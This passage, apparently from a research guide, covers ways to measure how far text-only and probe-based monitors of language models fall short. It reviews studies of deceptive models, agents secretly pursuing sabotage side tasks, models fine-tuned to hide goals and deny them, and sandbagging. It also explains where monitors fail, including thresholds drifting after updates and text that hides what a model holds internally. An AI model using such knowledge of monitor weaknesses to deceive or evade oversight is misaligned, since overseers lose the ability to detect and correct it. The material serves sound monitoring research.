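To benefit from this, the evaluator should score the floor, the monitor and the oracle on the same resampled test cases. Each round draws whole scenarios at random with replacement, as recommended earlier, and computes the three scores, the headroom and the share. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives its margin of error. The evaluator can't calculate the share's margin from separate margins for the three scores, because those margins leave out the correlations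 between the scores.

This procedure measures only the chance variation that comes from the choice of test set. Measuring the variation that comes from training requires refitting the floor predictor and the oracle with other training samples or seeds, as Garg did in the simulations.

A narrow range may be zero or negative in some rounds, which makes the share enormous or changes its sign. If this happens in more than a few rounds, the evaluator should omit the share and report that the data can't distinguish the floor from the ceiling. The headroom has no denominator, so it is still usable if it is reported with its own margin.

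Even a precise share should be reported with the raw scores. A monitor that scores 0.62 between a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.64 has recovered 50% of the range, as has one that scores 0.70 between 0.50 and 0.90. With the same information, the first could gain at most 2 more points and the second at most 20.

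## Comparing the oracle with monitors that read only text

There are two common explanations for a probe scoring higher than a text-only monitor. One is that the activations contain information missing from the text, such as a goal the model never mentions or a conclusion it has reached but not yet written down. The other is that the probe mostly detects text or context that a good text monitor could also use, and that the monitor it beat interpreted the text poorly, lacked some of it, or had no labelled examples to learn from. The auditor needs access to activations to close the gap if the first explanation is right, but a better text monitor could close much of it if the second is. The earlier finding that probes lose 8 to 38 points of AUROC without the revealing text supports the second explanation, at least for those probes and behaviours.

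Most published comparisons present the probe as a monitor to deploy, not as an oracle. Treating its score as a ceiling requires the four premises from the upper-bound argument, and no published comparison clearly meets all of them. The probe and the monitor must be tested on the same cases, the recorded state must contain everything relevant in the monitor's input, the probe must be close to the best possible, and its score must not be inflated.

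### Running one monitor with and without a probe

A direct way to measure what activations contribute is to give them to a monitor and see how much it improves. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim use this approach to study how useful deception probes are in practice. They compare white-box monitoring, where the monitor has access to a deception probe's activations at each token, with black-box monitoring, where it doesn't, and call the difference the black-to-white performance boost. They describe the boosts from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

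A white-box monitor that keeps all of the black-box monitor's input resembles a combined oracle, so the comparison doesn't need the independence premise. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a monitor's AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.87 when the probe's token scores are added to its input. The gain may be small because the text already reveals most of the deceptive replies, because the probe is weak, or because the monitor uses the list of token scores poorly. The result would show that this probe adds about 0.02 to this monitor's AUROC, but it wouldn't rule out a larger gain from activations.

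### Answers that activations reveal first

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early an observer can tell which answer a model will give to a multiple-choice question. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The label was the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. They cut off the written reasoning at many points and made three predictions at each:

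- An attention probe used one layer's activations up to that point.
- A text-only monitor, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, received the question and the reasoning so far.
- In "forced answering", the model itself had to choose an option immediately.

The test set had 528 questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best probes averaged 88% accuracy over all positions, compared with 25% for guessing. On one history question, the probe was over 90% confident before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, but the model then discussed all four options three times.

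On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the datasets, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy curve and the text monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. These figures don't measure headroom, because two parallel curves have a slope difference of zero however far apart they are.

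The same pattern appeared across model sizes. MMLU is harder for the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the probe on that model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A ceiling measured early in the reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model.

These results show that the written reasoning can lag far behind the activations, but text-only monitors don't necessarily have to. The researchers let Gemini answer "N/A" when the reasoning didn't yet support a prediction, to discourage it from solving the question itself. That is a sensible way to measure when the reasoning reveals the answer. But on an easy question, a monitor free to work out the answer would often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice immediately, because both models can probably answer it correctly. Forced answering, which requires only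 the text and a copy of the model, also predicted the final choice on MMLU well before the Gemini monitor did.

The probe's accuracy only partly meets the first premise for a ceiling estimate. Both methods had the same questions and labels, but the probe had to pick an option every time, while the monitor could abstain. The reported score also comes from the best layer, which may inflate it slightly. The third premise matters most here. Goodfire reports that linear probes on a single token were right at most 32% of the time. An evaluator who had tried only those would have estimated a ceiling just above chance and missed nearly all the room for improvement.

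### Catching sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate

*Telling FIBS* compares probes with text-only monitors of AI agents. Each agent has a legitimate main task, and in some runs the experimenters also instruct it to do a hidden side task that the user didn't ask for. The monitors score every step of a run. Steps from the first side-task action onwards count as positive, and all other steps, including every step of honest runs, count as negative. The data include 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two test suites for agents.

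The researchers trained the probes on a separate set of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes is false. To score a step, they add a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the agent's answer. The score is the difference between the probe's output for "No" and its output for "Yes". The probes use activations from six layers over the added question and answer. The text-only monitors are language models that rate each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. They receive the transcript up to that step, without the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

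The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text-only monitors. The differences were much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The best probe was also ahead on the other two agents tested this way. But in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the best text-only monitor was ahead at this false-alarm rate.

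The researchers recommend the probes for deployment because they cost far less to run than a language-model monitor. If we instead treat the probe's score as a ceiling for monitors, we need to know where its extra 25 points came from, and there is reason to doubt that they all came from information missing from the text. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, produced the labels by judging whether each action serves the main task or the side task, so it had to know what the side task was. A reader who also knows this can recover the labels from the text. The monitors couldn't see the system prompt, where the side task would normally be given, while the activations apparently still depended on it, so part of the gap may come from this withheld text.

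The text-only monitors may also have been weaker than necessary. Three commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the most capable models could monitor the same transcripts.

Some factors lower the probe's score and others raise it. The probes were still improving with more training data at 153,000 examples, so the best possible probe on these activations would probably score higher. But the researchers chose the best of four probe designs for each agent after seeing the results, and set every detector's threshold on the test data, both of which can inflate the score. The independence premise is also doubtful, because the monitors had the whole transcript of actions while the probes used six layers over one exchange.

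### Identical text with different labels

If two cases have exactly the same text but different labels, no text-only monitor can tell them apart, so a probe that does must be using the activations. *Telling FIBS* creates such cases by fine-tuning models to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models can give the same denial when only one has the goal, so one is lying and the other is telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A text-only monitor that didn't know which model it was reading would score about 0.5.

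This is good evidence that activations can reveal information that isn't in the text, because the goal is in the model's weights and the transcript doesn't identify the model. But the activations of two differently fine-tuned models could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. The researchers therefore also tested each of eight models separately, comparing its denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the model trained to underperform at mathematics.

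Even here, an auditor might not need activations. The researchers also asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the probe's 0.908. It requires only output probabilities, which the company could release.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions of the kind that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers and judging whether they were true, so a text-only monitor with the right knowledge could also do well. The researchers assumed that the only available monitors would share the models' false beliefs. Under that assumption, the probe has a large advantage over these monitors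 because they lack the right knowledge, not because they are missing any text.

EleutherAI tested how well a text monitor can detect lies when the model's reply contains no clue. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 60 questions that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all of them with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three language model judges separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

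The judges could predict the label because the questions differed. Language models learn from much the same text, so if one model can answer a question, another probably can too. The judge Qwen 3.5 9B's own ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions that were alike in whether the judge could answer them, the judges' success was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The judges also scored at chance on denials about the model itself, which involved no outside facts. A hidden goal trained into one model is also a fact about that model, so general knowledge doesn't help a judge detect it.

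An evaluator should therefore be careful about claiming that a label can't be predicted from text. The text-only floor is 0.5 only if everything the monitor sees, including the user's question, is the same in both classes.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with a wider range of alternatives. They tested whether a model's confidence in a physics answer changes when an irrelevant detail changes. In one problem, the model must find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and is also given the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36 joules whether the floor is 10 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability it gives that answer falls by 1.03 nats between the two versions, so the probability drops by almost two-thirds.

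The researchers wrote families of four prompts that differ only in one such detail, and used computer algebra to prove that the detail can't affect the answer. A family counts as sensitive if the log-probability falls by at least 0.5 nats from the first prompt to any of the others. The comparison used 135 families, of which 70 were sensitive. The probe received the layer-18 activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The researchers scored each family with a probe trained on the other 134.

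| Predictor | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge without examples | Text | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the chain of thought | Text | 0.599 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | Text | 0.651 |
| Comparing outputs on two versions | Model outputs | 0.668 |
| Nine measurements, such as entropy and prompt length | Prompt and output probabilities | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the next token | Output probabilities | 0.727 |
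| Probe | Activations | 0.760 |
| Probe input plus the nine measurements | Activations, prompt and output probabilities | 0.772 |

The probe is 11 points ahead of the best text-only predictor but only 3 points ahead of entropy. Mishra and colleagues scored the probe and entropy on the same resampled families and found a 95% interval of −7 to +14 points for the difference, so it is unclear which is better. At a 10% false-alarm rate, entropy caught 36% of the sensitive families and the probe caught 29%. Reading the activations appears valuable compared with reading text alone, but the benefit is uncertain for a company that can already log output probabilities.

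The combined oracle in the last row adds the nine measurements to the activations, which raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.772. The best possible score would not rise if the recorded activations already contained everything relevant in the other measurements, but a rise of 1.2 points on 135 families is too small to show that the activations lack something. Limited data can also make extra inputs unhelpful. For example, the model with nine measurements did worse than entropy alone, even though entropy is one of its inputs.

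The 0.760 figure probably isn't a reliable ceiling. It is the best result from 28 layers, and its interval doesn't account for that choice. In 71% of cases, the held-out family had a template similar to one in the training data. Holding out whole areas of physics gave an AUROC of 0.750, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the results with shuffled labels.

The text-only predictors may be even further from their limit. The largest drops in confidence occurred when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the irrelevant number was a torque of 6.9 newton-metres, the correct answer was 6.928, and the log-probability fell by 10 nats. Word frequencies can't capture this near match, and Mishra and colleagues report that the probe also captures it poorly. A text monitor that solved each problem and checked for a near match might outperform both, at least on those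 families.

### Word frequencies against probes on nine tasks

A trained probe has two advantages over an untrained reader, access to activations and access to labels, and the gap in their performance reflects both. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the two. They built nine tasks about a model's chain of thought, most using Qwen3-32B. The tasks include predicting whether the model is about to stop reasoning and whether it gave an answer because the user preferred that answer.

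The study tested linear probes, attention probes and probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into components that are more separate. The text-only monitors were GPT-5.2, which received a description of the task and sometimes a few examples, and a simple classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in most texts. The TF-IDF classifier and the probes learned from the same kind of labelled examples, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the value of activations.

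For the seven main tasks, the researchers scored each method by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. On average, the attention probes and the TF-IDF classifier scored well above chance on data unlike their training data. On six of all nine tasks, the best method other than GPT-5.2 beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. The researchers caution that probes and TF-IDF had an advantage because they could learn from many examples.

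The clearest case is predicting whether Qwen will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers continued each piece of reasoning 50 times and tested only the 58 pieces whose outcome was nearly always the same. Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90, even when trained on other subjects, while GPT-5.2 had 0.60 to 0.62 on the familiar data. The TF-IDF classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2 without using activations, so some of the relevant information was in the text itself. The 30-point gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 is therefore not enough to show that the activations held hidden information.

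GPT-5.2's main problem on this task was that it predicted too often that the model would stop. Its yes-or-no version answered yes in at least 97% of cases, although the correct answer was no in half of them. In another task, the researchers predicted whether Gemma 3 27B, after repeated criticism, would use a command that supposedly deletes it. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes scored highest when every method had to apply a threshold. Their AUROCs were similar to those of the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave graded scores, so most of that gap came from where the researchers had set the thresholds.

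On other tasks, the ranking of the methods depended on the data. In one task, the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the monitor has to decide whether the model followed the hint or reached the answer independently. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, the best probe 0.66 and TF-IDF 0.65, so the probes' scores couldn't be a ceiling on what a text monitor can achieve. On new questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46 and TF-IDF 0.40.

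Attention probes predicted how undecided the model still was partway through its reasoning with an R-squared of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.15 for TF-IDF. All three values became negative on new data. GPT-5.2 generally did better than probes at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, perhaps because it could estimate how much reasoning the question needed.

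Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which reading the chain of thought falls short, so we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are. They point out that text monitors already do well on most realistic tasks. The independence premise is also hard to judge, because some probes used only part of the available state.

### A competition in which text did better than expected

EleutherAI also took part in Aletheia's Quest, a month-long competition in July 2026 to detect lies told by language models. The organisers tested the entries on models with 27 to 120 billion parameters from three families. They established what a model believed by asking it a question repeatedly without pressure to lie, and labelled a later answer as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Entrants in the text track could read the conversation, question the model and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B,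 as a judge. Entrants in the other track could also use activations and output probabilities.

The table shows AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families. The baselines came from the organisers.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
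| EleutherAI, with model internals | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The baseline judge beat the best baseline probe by 11 points on average. EleutherAI raised the text-only score by another 17 points by giving the same small judge a better procedure. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the model's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of claims. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite order to cancel any preference for the option listed first. The team wrote that text monitoring "went much further than we expected".

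Adding model internals raised the team's score by only 2 points, from 0.926 to 0.945. The method that used internals took half of its score from the text-only judge and half from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply had been honest. It used a linear probe only on conversations with tool use where the judge found no checkable claims. The 2-point gain therefore combines the value of output probabilities and a little probing. The team that won on the last day also had a 2-point difference between its entries, which scored about 0.97 and 0.95.

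Activations may add more than 2 points for detecting other kinds of lies. Many of the lies tested were false statements about the world, such as the claim that hydrogen's atomic number is 2, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI suspects that current labelling methods make it difficult to build a dataset of lies that only a model's internals would reveal. The judge's knowledge would be little help on such a dataset, as with the hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*.

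The probes' scores also varied far more than the judge's. On Iris, one baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.989 for the Qwen model but 0.479 for the Nemotron model, while the judge had 0.964 and 0.970. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five fixed linear probes on a large collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and scored significantly below chance on at least one.

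### When a text-only monitor beats the probe

In several of these comparisons, a text-only monitor scored higher than the probe meant to estimate the ceiling. Suppose the auditor in the running example builds a new text monitor that has an AUROC of 0.94 on the same replies where the engineers' probe has 0.91. The headroom is now −3 points. With a floor of 0.60, the share recovered is (0.94 − 0.60) / (0.91 − 0.60) = 110%, which would be impossible if the probe's score were the true ceiling.

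If the difference is larger than the sampling error, the probe's score was not an upper bound. Writing *M* for the monitor's input and *H* for the recorded state, as before,

probe's score < monitor's score ≤ A(*M*) ≤ A(*M*, *H*)

The new monitor scores 0.94 from the text alone, so the ceiling for text and activations together is at least 0.94. The evaluator should then correct earlier results. The auditor's first monitor, at 0.78, had at least 16 points of headroom, not 13. The new monitor's own headroom is unknown because 0.94 is only a lower bound on the ceiling. If a combined oracle that includes the new monitor's score reaches 0.96 on fresh data, at least 2 more points are attainable with activations.

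The result doesn't show that the model's internal state lacks the information. If the transcript is complete, the full state almost certainly contains as much about the label as the text does. But the engineers may have recorded too little of that state, or their probe may have used it badly. Some baseline probes in the competition provide evidence of the second problem. One had an AUROC of 0.338 on the Gemma model's replies in Iris. Reversing the order of its scores would give 0.662, so the scores separated honest from deceptive replies, but in the opposite direction from the training data. The reversal relies on the test labels, so 0.662 isn't a fair score for a monitor. It does show that the activations can contain useful information even when a probe scores below the text monitor, or below chance.

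Better training examples can also let a probe outperform the text monitor, as McKenzie and colleagues found when they added labelled conversations from the real data to the probe's training set.

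## Comparing the oracle with monitors built for another model version or an earlier moment

A company that reads its chatbot's activations can still be missing some that its monitor needs. After the company updates the chatbot, its classifier is still fitted to the old version. If it wants to stop a bad reply halfway through, the activations from the end of the reply don't exist yet. In both cases, an evaluator can later fit a reference probe on the missing activations and measure how much better the monitor would have done with them.

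### Refitting a probe after an update

After an update, the oracle is a probe refitted on the new version's activations with fresh labels. The alternative that takes the least work is to keep running the old probe. Duan measured how much performance this loses, using linear probes on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan updated each model in up to 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new activations, for six layers and five training samples, which gave 2,520 results.

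Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
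| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The loss also depends on what the probe detects. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the difference.

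The 98% recovery mentioned earlier is Duan's median over 42 cases, where

recovery = (refitted score − stale score) / (original score − stale score)

If an update had lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, a recovery of 98% would bring it back to 0.898.

This recovery suggests that the updates moved the signal without erasing it. If fine-tuning changes the direction in which the activations of harmful and harmless prompts differ, the old probe measures the wrong direction, but a new probe can find the right one. Refitting would not have helped if a linear probe could no longer separate the two kinds of prompt.

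A refitted probe could also have learned to use a different clue from the old probe. Duan's other repair makes this less likely because it keeps the old probe. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by Duan's standard of regaining half the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, the map made the scores worse.

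All of Duan's labels describe the prompt, so they stay the same when the model changes. Labels for deception may change, because fine-tuning can affect which replies are deceptive. The company would then have to collect and label replies from the updated chatbot, and the ceiling could rise or fall.

### Probes on shared coordinates

Refitting takes new labels after every update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tries to avoid this by describing each case by its position relative to a fixed list of examples, called anchors. If *h* is the activation vector for a case and *a* is the vector for an anchor, the coordinate for that anchor is the angle between them:

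angle = arccos( *h*·*a* / (|*h*| |*a*|) )

With 300 anchors, each case is represented by 300 numbers, regardless of the model's size. The paper's main method joins the activations from many layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples about refusing requests. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUROC, while anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points and anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2.

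The reason for this advantage is unclear. Keeping the anchors' old activations worked about as well as recomputing them with the updated model, and sometimes better. If the method worked because angles stay the same when an update rotates all activations together, recomputing would probably have worked better. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, since anchored probes on single layers lost 6.5 to 13.0 points on the 7B model, more than ordinary probes did. The ordinary probes each used one layer, so an ordinary probe on all six layers might have held up just as well.

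The researchers also applied anchored probes to different models without using labels from those models. One task was to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. When they chose the source probe using labelled data from other models, the average AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.818 for anchored probes trained on the target models. The share recovered was therefore 88%, with chance (0.5) as the floor and the target-trained probes as the ceiling.

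On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. The transferred probe therefore recovered only 8% of the other probe's gain over chance. The model's early activations contained information about whether the answer would be correct, but the transferred probe could not use it. An evaluator who saw only the transferred probe's result might conclude that the activations contained almost no such information.

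### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC can stay the same even when an update causes a serious failure. If the update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but the old alarm threshold is now wrong. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15%.

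Shire and Kim (2026) report a very similar case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to a later public version of the model. When they moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

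The table shows five of their 18 tests. The change in false alarms is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data, so the figure in the first row is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
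| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. They fell by at least half in one test, but the probe's detection rate also fell by half, which an operator might notice only after the probe had missed many harmful prompts. Duan's staleness criteria, which use AUROC, would not have flagged any of the 18 probes.

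The tests give better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. Eight of the 10 large increases came from nine tests in which Shire and Kim gave instruction-trained models prompts without the formatting those models normally receive. In the other nine tests, two rates at least doubled and one fell by more than half. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Most of the change follows from the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If their mean changes from μ₀ to μ₁ and their standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, Shire and Kim replace each old score *x* with

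μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and count how many of the new scores exceed the old threshold. Across layers and updates in the second group, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases. Allowing only the mean to change did so in 73%. The formula explains a change after the fact and can't forecast it, because it uses scores from the updated model.

The company can correct the false-alarm rate without new labels if it has kept a sample of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored prompts through each updated model in the first group and used the probe's scores to set a new threshold. The average false-alarm rates returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. In the first row of the table, the probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. It had caught 79% with the old threshold because it was flagging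 far more prompts of every kind.

Refitting the probes changed their AUROC by a median of only 0.002 over 16 comparisons, so an evaluator who compared stale and refitted probes on AUROC alone would have found almost no headroom, even where the deployed monitor was raising 15 times as many false alarms. The comparison also needs the false-alarm rate and recall at the threshold in use. These are still needed after mapping the new activations back to the old ones, because one way of fitting such a map left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, although AUROC held up.

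However, resetting the threshold can't fix a poor ranking. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples, which removed almost all their refusals, then applied probes trained on the original models. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 tests, but with the original threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of them. In tests on four models, recalibrating the threshold on harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%. Two-thirds of the prompts in those tests were harmful, so the worst recalibrated probes were less accurate than a monitor that flagged everything, which would have been right 67% of the time.

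An evaluator can separate these problems by scoring four monitors on the same cases from the updated model:

1. the stale probe with its old threshold
2. the stale probe with a threshold reset on harmless prompts
3. the stale probe with the best threshold that labels can identify
4. the refitted probe, with its threshold chosen in the same way

The improvement from one step to the next shows how much of the gain comes from resetting the threshold, using labels to place it, and refitting the weights.

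All four monitors read the updated model's activations, so the gap between the stale and refitted probes measures how much refitting and fresh labels help, not how much access to the internal state helps. To estimate what the auditor loses by having only transcripts, the evaluator still has to compare the refitted probe with a text-only monitor of the updated model.

### Later states as a reference for early warnings

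The company might want to know after the first 50 tokens whether a reply will be deceptive. An evaluator could use a probe on the finished reply as the reference, but that probe benefits from text the monitor could not have seen. Because the model usually samples its tokens at random, no early monitor could fully predict that text, even with access to every activation and unlimited computing power.

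For example, suppose a model solves each problem by picking at random between two equally likely methods. One gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other 30%. Before the choice, every problem has the same 60% chance of success, so a monitor that runs then can't rank them better than random guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. A probe that detects the chosen method has an AUROC of 0.81. The 31-point gap comes entirely from the random choice, so a better early monitor could not reduce it.

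A similar calculation works in general if we measure performance by R-squared. Let *X* be the text at the early moment, and let *Y* be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Write *p*(early) and *p*(late) for the probability of success given the text at each moment, for someone who also has the model. The best possible R-squared at either moment is Var(*p*) / Var(*Y*). Since *p*(early) is the average of *p*(late) over the choices still to come, the variance of *p*(late) splits into the variance of *p*(early) plus whatever those choices add. Therefore,

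late ceiling − early ceiling = E[Var(*p*(late) | *X*)] / Var(*Y*)

No early monitor can close this part of the gap, which in the example is 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375 of the total. The useful headroom is only the distance between the monitor and the early ceiling.

To estimate the early ceiling, an evaluator can stop the model at the early moment, restart it many times from the same text, and use the share of successes as the prediction for another run. This takes a lot of compute, and the estimates are noisy. With ten restarts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the share is 16 percentage points. Ivanova and colleagues avoided most of this noise by keeping only cases whose outcome is nearly always the same.

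### Predicting correctness from the first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early a probe can predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. On 750 easy and 750 hard problems, David recorded the last layer's activations at ten points, from the 4th token of the reasoning to the 512th, and trained a linear probe at each. The AUROC was already 0.84 at the 4th token.

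The model always chose its most probable next token, so the argument about random choices doesn't apply here. The problem and the model's weights determine the whole solution, and someone with a copy of the model could run it to the end. Any advantage of a later probe would come from computation the model had done by then, which an early monitor could in principle do itself.

The early score should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the problem's difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, from which we can calculate that a predictor given only the label "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The baselines David reports, which use the length of the text so far and the uncertainty of the next token, reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens, so they are much too weak for this comparison. Within the two groups, the probe's AUROC after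 four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard, though it may still have been detecting finer differences in difficulty.

The probe did worse at later points, where it was tested on different and harder cases. Only 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached the 512th token, and most of those were for hard problems, so the drop is not clear evidence that the signal fades. An evaluator who compares an early monitor with a later probe should score both on the same solutions.

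Even on similar cases, a later probe may not score higher. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that, on mathematics, anchored probes trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.813 after 64 tokens, 0.818 after 128 and 0.809 after 256. Those probes averaged over all the tokens so far, which can dilute new information. The text at 256 tokens includes the text at 64, so the best attainable score at 256 can't be lower on the same cases. If the later probe is meant as a ceiling, it should also receive the earlier activations, and the evaluator should check that it uses them well.

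### Forecasting how often a model repeats its answer

Another way to deal with random choices is to predict a property of many runs instead of the outcome of one. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) predict how likely a model is to give the same answer if it tries again. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, ten times on each prompt and labelled each run with the share of the other valid runs that reached the same answer. This target averages over the random choices, so in principle only the noise from using ten runs prevents a perfect prediction.

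Their forecaster is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to predict this share from one complete run. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured shares.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the model | 0.568 |
| The same, without the written reasoning | 0.316 |
| Same design, trained from random weights | 0.477 |
| Unchanged model with a trained readout | 0.475 |

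The last row is in effect a flexible probe on the model's own activations. The fine-tuned copy scored higher than this probe, although it received only the text of the run, so an evaluator who used the probe's score as a ceiling would have set the ceiling too low. Fine-tuning let the copy compute information that wasn't available to the readout from the original activations.

Levy and colleagues also compared their approach with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without any training on the task. When the model to predict was Qwen3.5-2B, the correlations were 0.224 and 0.267, compared with 0.740 for the fine-tuned forecaster. As in the comparisons with text-only monitors, part of this gap comes from the forecaster's training on labelled examples.

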